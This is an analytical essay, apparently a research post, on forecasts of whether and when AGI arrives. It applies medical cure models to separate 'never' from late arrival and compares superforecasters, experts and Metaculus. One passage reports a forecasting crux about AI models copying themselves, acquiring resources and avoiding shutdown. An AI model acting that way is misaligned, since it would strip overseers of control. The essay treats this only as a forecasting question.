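Medical statisticians have a model for events that some people will never experience. After cancer treatment, some patients relapse and others are cured, and a *cure model* estimates the size of the cured group along with the timing of the relapses. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace these models back to work published in 1949 and 1952. Applied to AGI, never takes the place of the cure:

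S(t) = c + (1 − c) · U(t)

S(t) is the probability that AGI has not arrived by the end of year t, and c is the probability that it never arrives. U(t) is the probability that AGI has not arrived by the end of year t, given that it eventually does. U(t) falls to zero over time, so S(t) levels off at c.

If the hazard rate in those futures is constant after 2050, the superforecasters' two answers fix it for any chosen c:

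1. Subtract c from both probabilities of no AGI. With 10 points for never, 79.5 and 25.2 become 69.5 and 15.2.
2. Find the rate that takes the first number to the second in fifty years. Here it is ln(69.5 / 15.2) / 50, or about 3.0% a year.
3. For 2150, shrink the second number by the same factor again, which turns 15.2 into 3.3, and add c back to get 13.3%.

| Never | Hazard rate after 2050 | No AGI by 2050 | No AGI by 2100 | No AGI by 2150 | No AGI by 2200 |
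|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.3% | 79.5% | 25.2% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 3.0% | 79.5% | 25.2% | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| 20 points | 4.9% | 79.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

(The rates are continuous ones. The chance in a single year is slightly lower, 4.8% in the last row.)

All three rows fit both answers exactly, so the answers give no reason to prefer one of them. A larger share for never simply goes with a faster arrival in the remaining futures. The rows separate only after 2100, which means that one more question, about 2150, would help a great deal. If A, B and D are the probabilities of no AGI by 2050, 2100 and 2150, the model gives

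c = (A·D − B²) / (A + D − 2B)

An answer of 13.3% for 2150 recovers the 10 points, but the result is sensitive to rounding. If that answer is off by 2.5 points, the estimate of never moves by about 4 points.

The superforecasters' 1% forecast for 2030 also leaves the split between late arrival and never unsettled. If never gets no probability, their hazard rate roughly doubles around 2050, from 1.1% to 2.3% a year. If never gets 20 percentage points, the rate more than triples, from 1.4% to 4.9%. Anyone who finds such a sharp acceleration implausible has a mild reason to assign less to never, but a forecaster might well expect the decisive breakthroughs in the second half of the century.

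These calculations also treat medians as if they came from one person. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, a second gives 20% and 95%, and a third gives 60% and 65%. The medians are 20% and 75%, a pair of answers that none of the three gave but that is very close to the superforecasters' medians. They imply a hazard rate of 2.3%, while the three forecasters' own rates are 2.6%, 5.5% and 0.3%. The most that each could put on never is 25%, 5% and 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this problem by running the calculation on each person's answers, but it would still need an answer for a year after 2100.

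### What medical statisticians say about short follow-up

Doctors face the same difficulty when a trial ends early. A patient who has not relapsed by then may be cured or may relapse later, and *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls the two cases "observationally indistinguishable". In theory, doctors can estimate the cured share reliably only if the trial outlasts the latest possible relapse. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) points out that hardly any trial does. It proposes a looser standard, under which a trial is long enough if an uncured patient has only a small chance, such as 1%, of relapsing after it ends.

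The tutorial describes a test of this kind. It compares the share of uncured patients who have not relapsed when the trial ends with the share of all patients who have not. The first share divided by the second should be below 5%. For a forecast, the end of the trial corresponds to the last year the question covers. If never gets 10 of the 25.2 points left after 2100, late arrival gets the other 15.2. That is 16.9% of the 90 points for AGI ever arriving, and dividing 16.9% by 25.2% gives a ratio of 67%. If never gets 20 points, the ratio is 26%. It falls below 5% only if never gets at least 24.2 points. A horizon of 2100 is therefore long enough only for someone who already believes that almost the whole remainder is never.

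Silva-Resende and colleagues calculate how much further into the future a study's forecasts would have to extend. One of their criteria requires the curve to come within a chosen distance of its final level. If that distance is one percentage point, the superforecasters' forecasts would have to extend to about 2190 with 10 percentage points assigned to never, and to about 2134 with 20.

Ending follow-up too soon often makes the cured share look too large, because late relapses count as cures. Someone who reads the superforecasters' 25.2% as the probability of never makes the same mistake, since that reading counts late arrival as never. With fitted models, the error can go either way. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times, in which early estimates of average survival differed from later ones in no predictable direction.

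One simple check is whether the curve has flattened by the cutoff. A plateau suggests that some of the remainder belongs to never, but the lack of one is only weak evidence for late arrival. The tutorial plots one arm of a leukaemia trial over two periods. After one year the curve is still falling, but over seven years it ends in a long plateau. The superforecasters' forecast resembles the one-year plot, since their probability of AGI rises by 54 points between 2050 and 2100. F1's rises by only 3 points, and F1 put the probability that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%, as a plateau would suggest. But F6 gave the same range, even though F6's curve rises by 15 points with no sign of a plateau.

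Statisticians can estimate the cured share of patients from a trial that ended too soon. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare, extreme events, to extrapolate beyond the last observation. Such methods still need an assumption about the unobserved part of the curve, and three points from a forecaster provide far less data than a trial's patients. But forecasters can be asked now what they think about 2150, while a trial must run longer to produce later data.

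### A hazard rate that keeps falling

So far we have assumed a constant hazard rate, but the rate might fall over time. Each year without AGI is some evidence that AGI is hard to build, so the chance for the following year should be a little lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating such chances, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how to apply the idea to AI by treating each calendar year as one attempt. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, there had been 67 failures by the end of 2022. Laplace's rule then gives a 53% chance of AGI by 2100 and reaches 90% only in 2634. The probability that AGI never arrives is still zero, but the average arrival date is infinite because the remaining probability shrinks so slowly.

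Davidson (2021), in the Open Philanthropy report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, does not accept those numbers and identifies "severe problems" with the plain rule. One is that it gives the first attempt, in 1956, a 50% chance of producing AGI. Davidson's more general rules let the analyst choose that first chance and how quickly failures lower it. According to Epoch AI's summary, these rules give an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2100.

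A falling hazard rate also fits the superforecasters' answers. Suppose the rate after 2050 is 1/(t + 23), where t is the number of years since 2050. It falls from 4.3% a year in 2050 to 1.4% in 2100, and the resulting forecast matches both medians. The probability that AGI has not arrived is 15% in 2150, 10.7% in 2200 and 3.9% in 2500, all of it late arrival. An analyst who put the 15% into the cure model's formula would assign nearly 13 percentage points to never, when the correct figure in this case is zero. Even with a question about 2150, an analyst therefore can't separate never from very late arrival without knowing how the hazard rate behaves.

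The rate may not fall at all if effort grows. Davidson also tries counting attempts in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, so a boom in AI research means many attempts each year. Another extension in the report gives some probability to AGI being impossible, which combines a falling rate with a chance that AGI never arrives. That combination is probably the most realistic, but two or three answers from a forecaster are too few to estimate it.

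### Adding up the causes of never

Instead of working from the shape of a curve, a forecaster can estimate each cause of never and combine them. Let i be the probability that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, let h be its hazard rate and k the combined yearly rate of events that would stop it for good, such as a fatal catastrophe or a permanent ban. If both rates are constant,

never = i + (1 − i) · k / (h + k)

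The fraction is the chance that one of the stopping events comes before AGI. For example, if there is a 2% chance that AGI is impossible, a 3% yearly hazard rate for its arrival if it is possible, a 0.2% yearly rate of fatal catastrophe and a 0.1% yearly rate of permanent bans or abandonment, the probability that AGI never arrives is about 11%.

A forecaster who added up the risks over a century instead of using the formula would get 18% for catastrophe, 10% for bans and abandonment, and 2% for impossibility, for a 30% chance that AGI never arrives. That is nearly three times too high because a catastrophe or ban counts only if it comes before AGI, as in the XPT team's argument from extinction. If AGI's hazard rate is 1% a year instead of 3%, the same risks give about a 25% chance that it never arrives.

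This method has the advantage of making forecasters say what they mean by never. Its main weakness is that they have to decide which setbacks would be permanent. One XPT team, quoted by Hadshar, argued that hostile states, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners who want computing power would attack AI systems and so slow AGI's development, and "perhaps at times" reverse it. Such attacks would prevent AGI from ever arriving only if they kept succeeding forever. Forecasters may also overlook a cause, or treat causes as independent when they aren't. A great war, for instance, would make a lasting ban more likely.

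### Asking the forecasters directly

The most reliable way to learn how someone divides the remainder is to ask them. An organiser could add a fourth question to those about 2030, 2050 and 2100: if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2100, how likely is it to arrive by the end of 2200?

The cure model's answer is 90% in the version that assigns no points to never, 57% in the version that assigns 10, and 20% in the version that assigns 20. These answers span 70 points, compared with about 12 for the question about 2150, so rounding does much less harm. Whatever the shape of the curve, an answer of 57% means that at least 14 of the superforecasters' 25.2 points are for late arrival and at most 11 are for never.

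Those are only limits. The falling hazard rate, which assigns no probability to never, gives 58% for the same question, almost the same as the cure model with 10 points. To tell these two views apart, the organiser has to ask for the probability that AGI never arrives. Having both answers also helps catch errors, because someone who answers 57% to the first question and puts 20% on never has made a mistake.

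People may find both questions hard. To answer the conditional one, they have to imagine a world without AGI until 2100 and consider why, since a century of failed research and a century of strict regulation suggest different futures. Some might ignore the condition and give their overall probability for 2200. The question about never invites vague answers. F1 and F6, for example, each gave a range ten points wide. Organisers would also have to specify whether "never" includes catastrophes, a detail missing from Manifold's market.

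### Why Metaculus left under 2% and the superforecasters 25%

Metaculus' 1.7% and the superforecasters' 25.2% cover different horizons and date from different times, so the gap between them may not reflect a deep disagreement about whether AGI is coming at all.

Epoch AI's review recorded the Metaculus forecast for 11 October 2022, less than three weeks before the XPT closed, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

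| Forecast | No AGI by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on Bostrom, October 2022 | 2100 | 25.2% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2100 | 17% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2193 | 10% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 2199 | 2.7% |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 2199 | 1.7% |

(Epoch AI filled gaps in its tables with fitted curves, so the 17% and 10% may be approximate.)

Of the 23.5-point gap, about 7 points come from the later horizon and about 8 from the passage of time, though this split depends on which is calculated first. By early 2025, Metaculus users probably had only 4% to 9% of their probability left after 2100, so the later horizon accounts for 2 to 7 points if measured on that date. In either order, the two together account for about 15 points, which leaves only about 8 for differences between the groups and their questions.

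A higher bar could account for most of those 8 points. On the XPT's other question, which used four tests similar to Metaculus', the superforecasters' percentiles imply an 11% to 20% chance of no advanced AI by 2100, a range that includes Metaculus' 17%. In December 2024, the gap between Metaculus' two questions was smaller, with 2.7% of the probability after 2199 on the general question and 1.0% on the weakly general one, but by then there was little probability left for a higher bar to affect.

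The remainder also depends on who is forecasting. Metaculus users left a similar remainder to the XPT superforecasters on a harder set of tests, so they must have been somewhat more confident that AI would pass. One XPT team thought Metaculus users underestimated how difficult it would be for a single system to master several tasks. The two groups disagreed far more about the date than about whether AI would pass such tests by 2100. The median date was 2039 on Metaculus and 2060 among the superforecasters. The number of Metaculus forecasters on the general AI question also grew, from 314 in October 2022, as counted by Epoch AI, to 1,437 in December 2024. Some of the fall from 10% to 2.7% may therefore have come from newcomers rather than from earlier forecasters changing their minds.

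The curve's default tail is the hardest explanation to test. On an evenly spaced range, a single logistic curve with the median and upper quartile from February 2025 would put almost no probability after 2199 beyond the 0.1% minimum that Metaculus imposes. Users who draw only one such curve therefore give almost nothing to late arrival or never, whatever they think. But the default tail cannot explain the whole forecast. A symmetrical curve with the 10% year and median from October 2022 would have reached 90% in 2053, whereas the combined forecast reached it in 2193. Enough users must have placed probability far into the future, with a second curve or a very wide one, to produce that difference.

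The default may still have helped shrink the remainder. A user who moves a single curve earlier and narrows it, for example after an impressive new model comes out, also pulls its tail back from the upper bound, and so lowers the probability of never without having thought about it. To find out how often that happened, Metaculus would have to compare individual users' curves before and after such changes, or ask users about never separately.

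## Why superforecasters and experts disagreed

Superforecasters and experts in the XPT also disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would come by 2100. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters left a 25.2% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100, and the experts as a whole left 15.0%. The medians for 2030 and 2050 show roughly when this 10-point gap develops.

### Most of the gap opens before 2050

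For each period, the medians give a chance that AGI arrives in it, provided that it has not arrived earlier:

chance in the period = [F(end) − F(start)] / [1 − F(start)]

The superforecasters' probability of AGI rises from 1.0% by 2030 to 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. This implies a 20% chance (19.5/99) that AGI arrives by 2050 if it hasn't arrived by 2030, and a 68% chance (54.3/79.5) that it arrives by 2100 if it hasn't arrived by 2050. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups, treating each median as one person's forecast and Bostrom's affirmation as the arrival of AGI.

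| Period | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2030 to 2050, if not before | 20% | 44% | 41% |
| 2050 to 2100, if not before | 68% | 72% | 76% |

The experts gave AGI about twice the chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050 that the superforecasters did. For the period after 2050, the three groups' estimates are within 8 points of each other. Suppose the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 45.5% chance of AGI by 2050 and kept their own 68% chance that AGI would arrive by 2100 if it had not arrived by 2050. They would then have given a 17.3% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100, which closes about 8 points of the 10-point gap between the two groups.

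The question on advanced AI shows a similar pattern. The superforecasters' median year was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046. The gap between the median and the 95th percentile was 60 years for the superforecasters and 51 for the experts, so the two groups expected a fairly similar pace after their respective median years.

This doesn't prove that the groups agree on the chance that AGI never arrives. The table would be the same if the superforecasters meant all of their 25.2 points as never and the experts meant all of their 15 as late arrival, or the reverse. Similar chances for 2050 to 2100 can also come from different beliefs. In the cure model, a superforecaster who puts nothing on never and expects AGI at a rate of 2.3% a year after 2050 gets a 68% chance for that half-century. An expert who puts 10 points on never and expects AGI at a rate of 4.4% a year if it comes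 at all gets 72%.

### Recent trends against the long view

Hadshar sorts the arguments by team, not by type of forecaster, so they show what people disagreed about more clearly than why superforecasters and experts disagreed. One team described its split on the advanced AI question. A few members expected advanced AI within a decade because of the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. The team thought its members differed mainly in whether they projected very recent trends or took the long view.

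Those who projected recent trends thought a language model might pass the Turing test within a decade if models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which rumours about GPT-4 suggested they would. They also saw Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, as a sign that a single system could handle very different tasks.

This disagreement is consistent with a gap in the forecasts for the next few decades, since a recent trend affects those most. But the long view only partly matches the superforecasters' forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession, which counts each year since 1956 as a failed attempt, gives an 11% chance for the years up to 2030, far more than their 1%. It gives 21% for 2030 to 2050, almost exactly their figure, and 34% for 2050 to 2100, half of theirs. The superforecasters were therefore doing more than extending a long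 record of failure. They seem to have expected little progress at first and much faster progress later in the century.

### Whether scaling is enough

The argument about trends rested on a technical question, whether developers can reach AGI with more computing power and data, without further theoretical breakthroughs, as the scaling hypothesis holds. One team wrote that the hypothesis had recently become more popular, which made early dates more credible. Another team thought AGI would need "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts", whose timing is extremely hard to predict.

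A third argument was that fast progress is a poor guide to how far a method can go. One team argued that earlier approaches to AI had also expanded what machines could do before reaching their limits. Such progress follows an S-shaped curve, the team said, and nobody can tell from the steep part where it will flatten. The team also cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Money was another limit. By one calculation, if spending on AI training kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets.

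One team thought that some bottlenecks would probably remain despite more computing power and data, but admitted that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress. It also pointed out that AI would not have to overcome every bottleneck for Bostrom to affirm AGI's existence this century.

A simple example shows how much of the gap this one question could explain. Suppose everybody agrees on two things:

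- If scaling is enough, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and is certain by 2100.
- If it is not enough, AGI has a 10% chance by 2050 and a 70% chance by 2100.

Under these assumptions, a forecaster who gives scaling a 13% chance of being enough gets the superforecasters' 20.5% probability of AGI by 2050, and one who gives it a 44% chance gets the experts' 45.5%. These two forecasters would leave 26% and 17% for AGI arriving after 2100 or never, close to the 25% and 15% that the two groups left. Other assumptions would also fit, but these show that the groups could have disagreed only about scaling.

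In this example, AGI always arrives eventually unless scaling fails. If it never arrives in a tenth of the futures in which scaling fails, the superforecasters give "never" a probability of about 9% and the experts about 6%. This small difference would not reflect any disagreement about whether AGI is possible or how likely a catastrophe is.

### Missed predictions and borrowed forecasts

Several teams gave less weight to early dates because earlier forecasters had been wrong. They cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 had been too optimistic, and the general tendency of AI experts and enthusiasts to expect too much too soon. Other forecasters replied that machine learning had recently reached milestones sooner than expected, and that AI researchers often achieve a seemingly impossible task within a decade or two of setting it.

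The failed predictions and the recent surprises are compatible, because the predictions were mostly about general intelligence and the surprises were about narrower abilities. As one team put it, AI for a specific domain is not the same as AGI. The dispute is then about how far progress in narrow abilities is evidence of progress toward general intelligence, and neither track record settles that.

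On a question about the risk of an AI catastrophe, one team reported that some of its forecasters "question if it will reach the AGI stage at all" because earlier predicted dates had been missed. This is one of the few arguments in Hadshar's extracts that is clearly about AGI never arriving, but it is weak. A failed prediction of AGI by 2000 shows that the forecaster was wrong about the date, and is only slight evidence that AGI will never arrive.

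Forecasters also drew on each other's forecasts. One team thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had long studied the question, unless there were strong arguments against their views. It cited Metaculus, Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had recently moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Another team answered that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology.

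Deferring to such sources raises forecasts for 2050 especially, because most of the years they give for a 50% chance fall between 2040 and 2060. Forecasters learn very little from them about the chance that AGI never arrives. On the Bostrom question, one team listed four estimates from a summary by Holden Karnofsky, which gave probabilities of 67%, 70%, 80% and 20% by 2100. All four stop at 2100, so a forecaster who relied on them would have remainders of 33%, 30%, 20% and 80% but no guidance on how to divide each between later arrival and never.

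### Catastrophe and deliberate slowdown

A forecaster might doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100 because a catastrophe could prevent it, but this does not easily explain why the superforecasters doubted it more than the experts did. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. If fear of catastrophe had been the main reason for doubt, the experts should have given the higher probability of no AGI by 2100, but they gave 15% and the superforecasters gave 25%.

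The experts' smaller remainder may therefore include a higher probability that AGI never arrives than its size suggests. If permanent catastrophe accounted for 8 of their 15 points and 5 of the superforecasters' 25, the experts would think AGI less likely ever to arrive, at least as far as catastrophe is concerned. The actual difference is probably smaller, because much of the experts' pessimism was about AI itself. They gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%, and an AI able to do that would usually already count as AGI.

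Teams also mentioned governments or developers deliberately slowing AI. One expected legislation or public resistance if people came to fear the technology, and another listed an intentional slowdown as a reason for a later date. The team that raised war as a cause of delay noted that a war could also start an arms race and speed AI up.

### Who answered, and who left

The gap also depends on which experts answered. Only five AI specialists forecast the Bostrom question. Even if they were a random sample, the median of all AI specialists would fall between their lowest and highest answers about 94% of the time, and between their second-lowest and second-highest only 63% of the time. With so few people, the specialists' 13% remainder could easily have been half or twice as large.

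They were not a random sample either, because people chose whether to enter the tournament, whether to stay and which questions to answer. The reported drop-out rates were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers' 2025 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. Those figures match the drop-out rates only if the tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so Hadshar's post probably swaps the two starting numbers. On the corrected numbers, a little over a third of the superforecasters and about a fifth of the experts answered the Bostrom question.

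Drop-out could have biased the experts' median in either direction. Specialists who thought AGI was a fantasy may have lost patience with the questions and left, leaving the more bullish ones. Busy researchers at leading AI companies may have left too, and they might have given the earliest dates. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the participant Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers, however, say the expert sample included well-published AI researchers from top laboratories, along with graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

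Selection probably does not explain the whole gap. Far more people answered the survey after the tournament, and the experts' median for AGI by 2070 was again about twice the superforecasters' (25% against 13%). The ratio for 2050 on the Bostrom question was similar. The AI specialists in the survey gave 20%, which is closer to the superforecasters' figure and again suggests that the five specialists in the tournament were unusually bullish.

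### What each group's record covers

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts were credible because they knew their fields, and the superforecasters because they had forecast accurately over short periods. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than people who work in the same field.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the average question in one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters was open for 214 days. The period from the end of the XPT to the end of 2100 is more than 130 times as long. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some political questions over 25 years, though the experts were much less accurate over that period than over two years or less. This is mild evidence that expertise helps with long-range forecasts, but it comes from a field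 where things change slowly.

The tournament's short-run questions have not settled whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 of them. Neither group has been scored on predicting that a technology will never arrive. That would require their forecasts about inventions that people expected but that turned out to be impossible or were permanently abandoned.

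### Four months without agreement

The tournament gave both groups four months to persuade each other. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" and large disagreements at the end.

On the Bostrom question, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by 42%, while that of the domain experts' answers rose by 207%. On the advanced AI question, it fell by 38% for the superforecasters and rose by 35% for the experts. The superforecasters' answers thus moved closer to each other, which doesn't necessarily mean they moved closer to the experts'.

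One person could have caused the 207% rise in the standard deviation. For example, the five domain experts might have begun with answers of 80%, 84%, 87%, 90% and 94% for 2100. If the lowest then fell to 53% and the others didn't change, the standard deviation would rise by about 205%, but the median would stay at 87%. The published median would therefore not reflect the 47% that this person left for late arrival and never.

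In their journal paper, the organisers offer a psychological explanation for the lack of agreement. People who weighed the evidence impartially should have learned from each other over four months. People who look for evidence that confirms their views would not, and they may look for it more freely when no embarrassing result is due for decades. As support, the organisers report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be about the long run.

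The explanation applies especially well to forecasts of whether AGI will ever arrive, because no result could disprove the claim that it will still come. But it does not show which group was wrong. Superforecasters who expected little from AI before 2050 would not have their forecasts tested for decades either. And experts could have had good reasons to expect small changes at first and large ones later. Their long-run forecasts would then look extreme even if they had weighed the evidence fairly.

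The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, had two evaluators assess the XPT report in the summer of 2024. It later used the AI model Claude 4.5 to compare the report with the journal paper. According to this comparison, some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but several major suggestions had led to no changes, including the request for more statistical metrics and inference. The comparison also found no formal analysis of whether drop-out biased the results, which the evaluators had suggested, and less discussion of drop-out than in the original report, perhaps because journals limit length.

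Those requests matter especially for the Bostrom question. With a margin of error, readers would have had reason not to compare 13% with 15%, and an analysis of drop-out might have shown whether the experts who left had given later dates than those who stayed. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might have been mistaken, or that the changes might be unnecessary, and invited the organisers to respond.

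### The debate of 2023

The participants may have disagreed because they had not argued enough. The institute tested this in spring 2023 by bringing together eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven concerned experts. In the XPT, all the sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

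The debate lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, and each had to summarise the other's position. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would do most to change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

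Most participants changed their forecasts, but the two groups stayed far apart. The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, rather than to anything they heard in the debate. In a closing survey, each side could list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

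The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, who began 22.7 points apart, a Yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, while a No would narrow it to about 19. The gap would widen after a Yes because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic only a little. Given a 22% chance of Yes, the expected gap was about 5% smaller than the starting gap.

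The XPT's forecasts of AGI have the same limitation. If 2030 passes without Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, and everyone updates consistently, the superforecasters' probability of no affirmation by 2100 rises from 25.2% to 25.5%, and the domain experts' from 13.0% to 14.3%. The gap between the groups shrinks from about 12 points to 11. If 2050 also passes without an affirmation, the probabilities rise to only 32% and 24%, because both groups thought AGI likely to arrive in the following fifty years even if it had not arrived by 2050.

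The two sides also discounted each other's judgment. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The concerned group would learn a great deal if leading AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. Two groups can therefore keep disagreeing when each defers only to its own side.

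Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

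### Powerful AI by 2100, and the centuries after

The debate also showed most clearly that such groups can agree about arrival by 2100 and still disagree about almost everything else. The institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median probability that nobody would develop it by 2100 was 10% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned group. Participants assumed that nothing other than AI would cause human extinction first, so these figures exclude the possibility that powerful AI never arrives because something else wipes out humanity.

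On the Bostrom question, superforecasters left 10 percentage points more probability than experts for arrival after the cutoff or never. In this debate, the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, left slightly less than the other side. This may be partly because the debate's definition covers only cognitive work, which is probably an easier test than Bostrom's, and because GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, just before the debate. The institute also chose the sceptics for their views on extinction, not on when AGI would arrive, so they may not represent superforecasters in general.

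The groups had very different expectations for earlier in the century. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and a delay before businesses adopted new systems.

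Most of these are arguments for later effects, and some sceptics said so directly. One explained that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The institute tested this with a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. It asked for the probability that one of them would happen in each of three periods:

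| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The table separates the effects of a later horizon and a wider set of outcomes, which the headline figures combine. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' (20% against 0.12%). Widening the set of outcomes while keeping the horizon at 2100 reduces the ratio to less than 5, and extending the horizon to a thousand years reduces it to about 1.3 (40% against 30%). In percentage points, only the longer horizon narrows the gap, which grows from about 20 points to 27 with the wider set of outcomes and then falls to 10 over a thousand years.

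The sceptics gave a 92.4% chance that none of these outcomes would happen by 2100. About 22 of those percentage points were for harm after 2100, and the other 70 were for no such harm within a thousand years. A question that stopped at 2100 would have combined the two. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years. The institute could learn this only because it also asked about later periods.

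The institute did not ask the same about the arrival of powerful AI, so there is no similar breakdown of the 10% and 12%. Its closest question was when, "if ever", AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "Never", which the institute takes to mean that they thought displacement less than 50% likely at any date. That answer is not a forecast that AGI will never arrive, because a person can expect machines to outperform people at almost all cognitive work and still expect people to remain in charge of them.

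## How the 2022 forecasts look in late 2026

The earliest AGI cutoff in the XPT is the end of 2030, so none has passed yet. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. For now, one can check how both groups did on the tournament's short-run questions, compare their 2030 forecasts with what AI can already do, and look at what similar groups forecast today.

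### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute presumably reaches that total by counting each date or part of the original 59 questions separately. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute compared the participants with a sample of educated members of the public and with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

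Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend.

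AI did not follow the slow pattern. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
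| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of the four outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same surge in language models drove all four outcomes, so they were not independent. Treated as a single event, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

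The experts' AI forecasts may have been better partly because of a habit of expecting fast progress in their own field. Such a habit would also help explain why experts did worse than superforecasters on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture from the air than companies achieved, and the experts' forecast was again further off.

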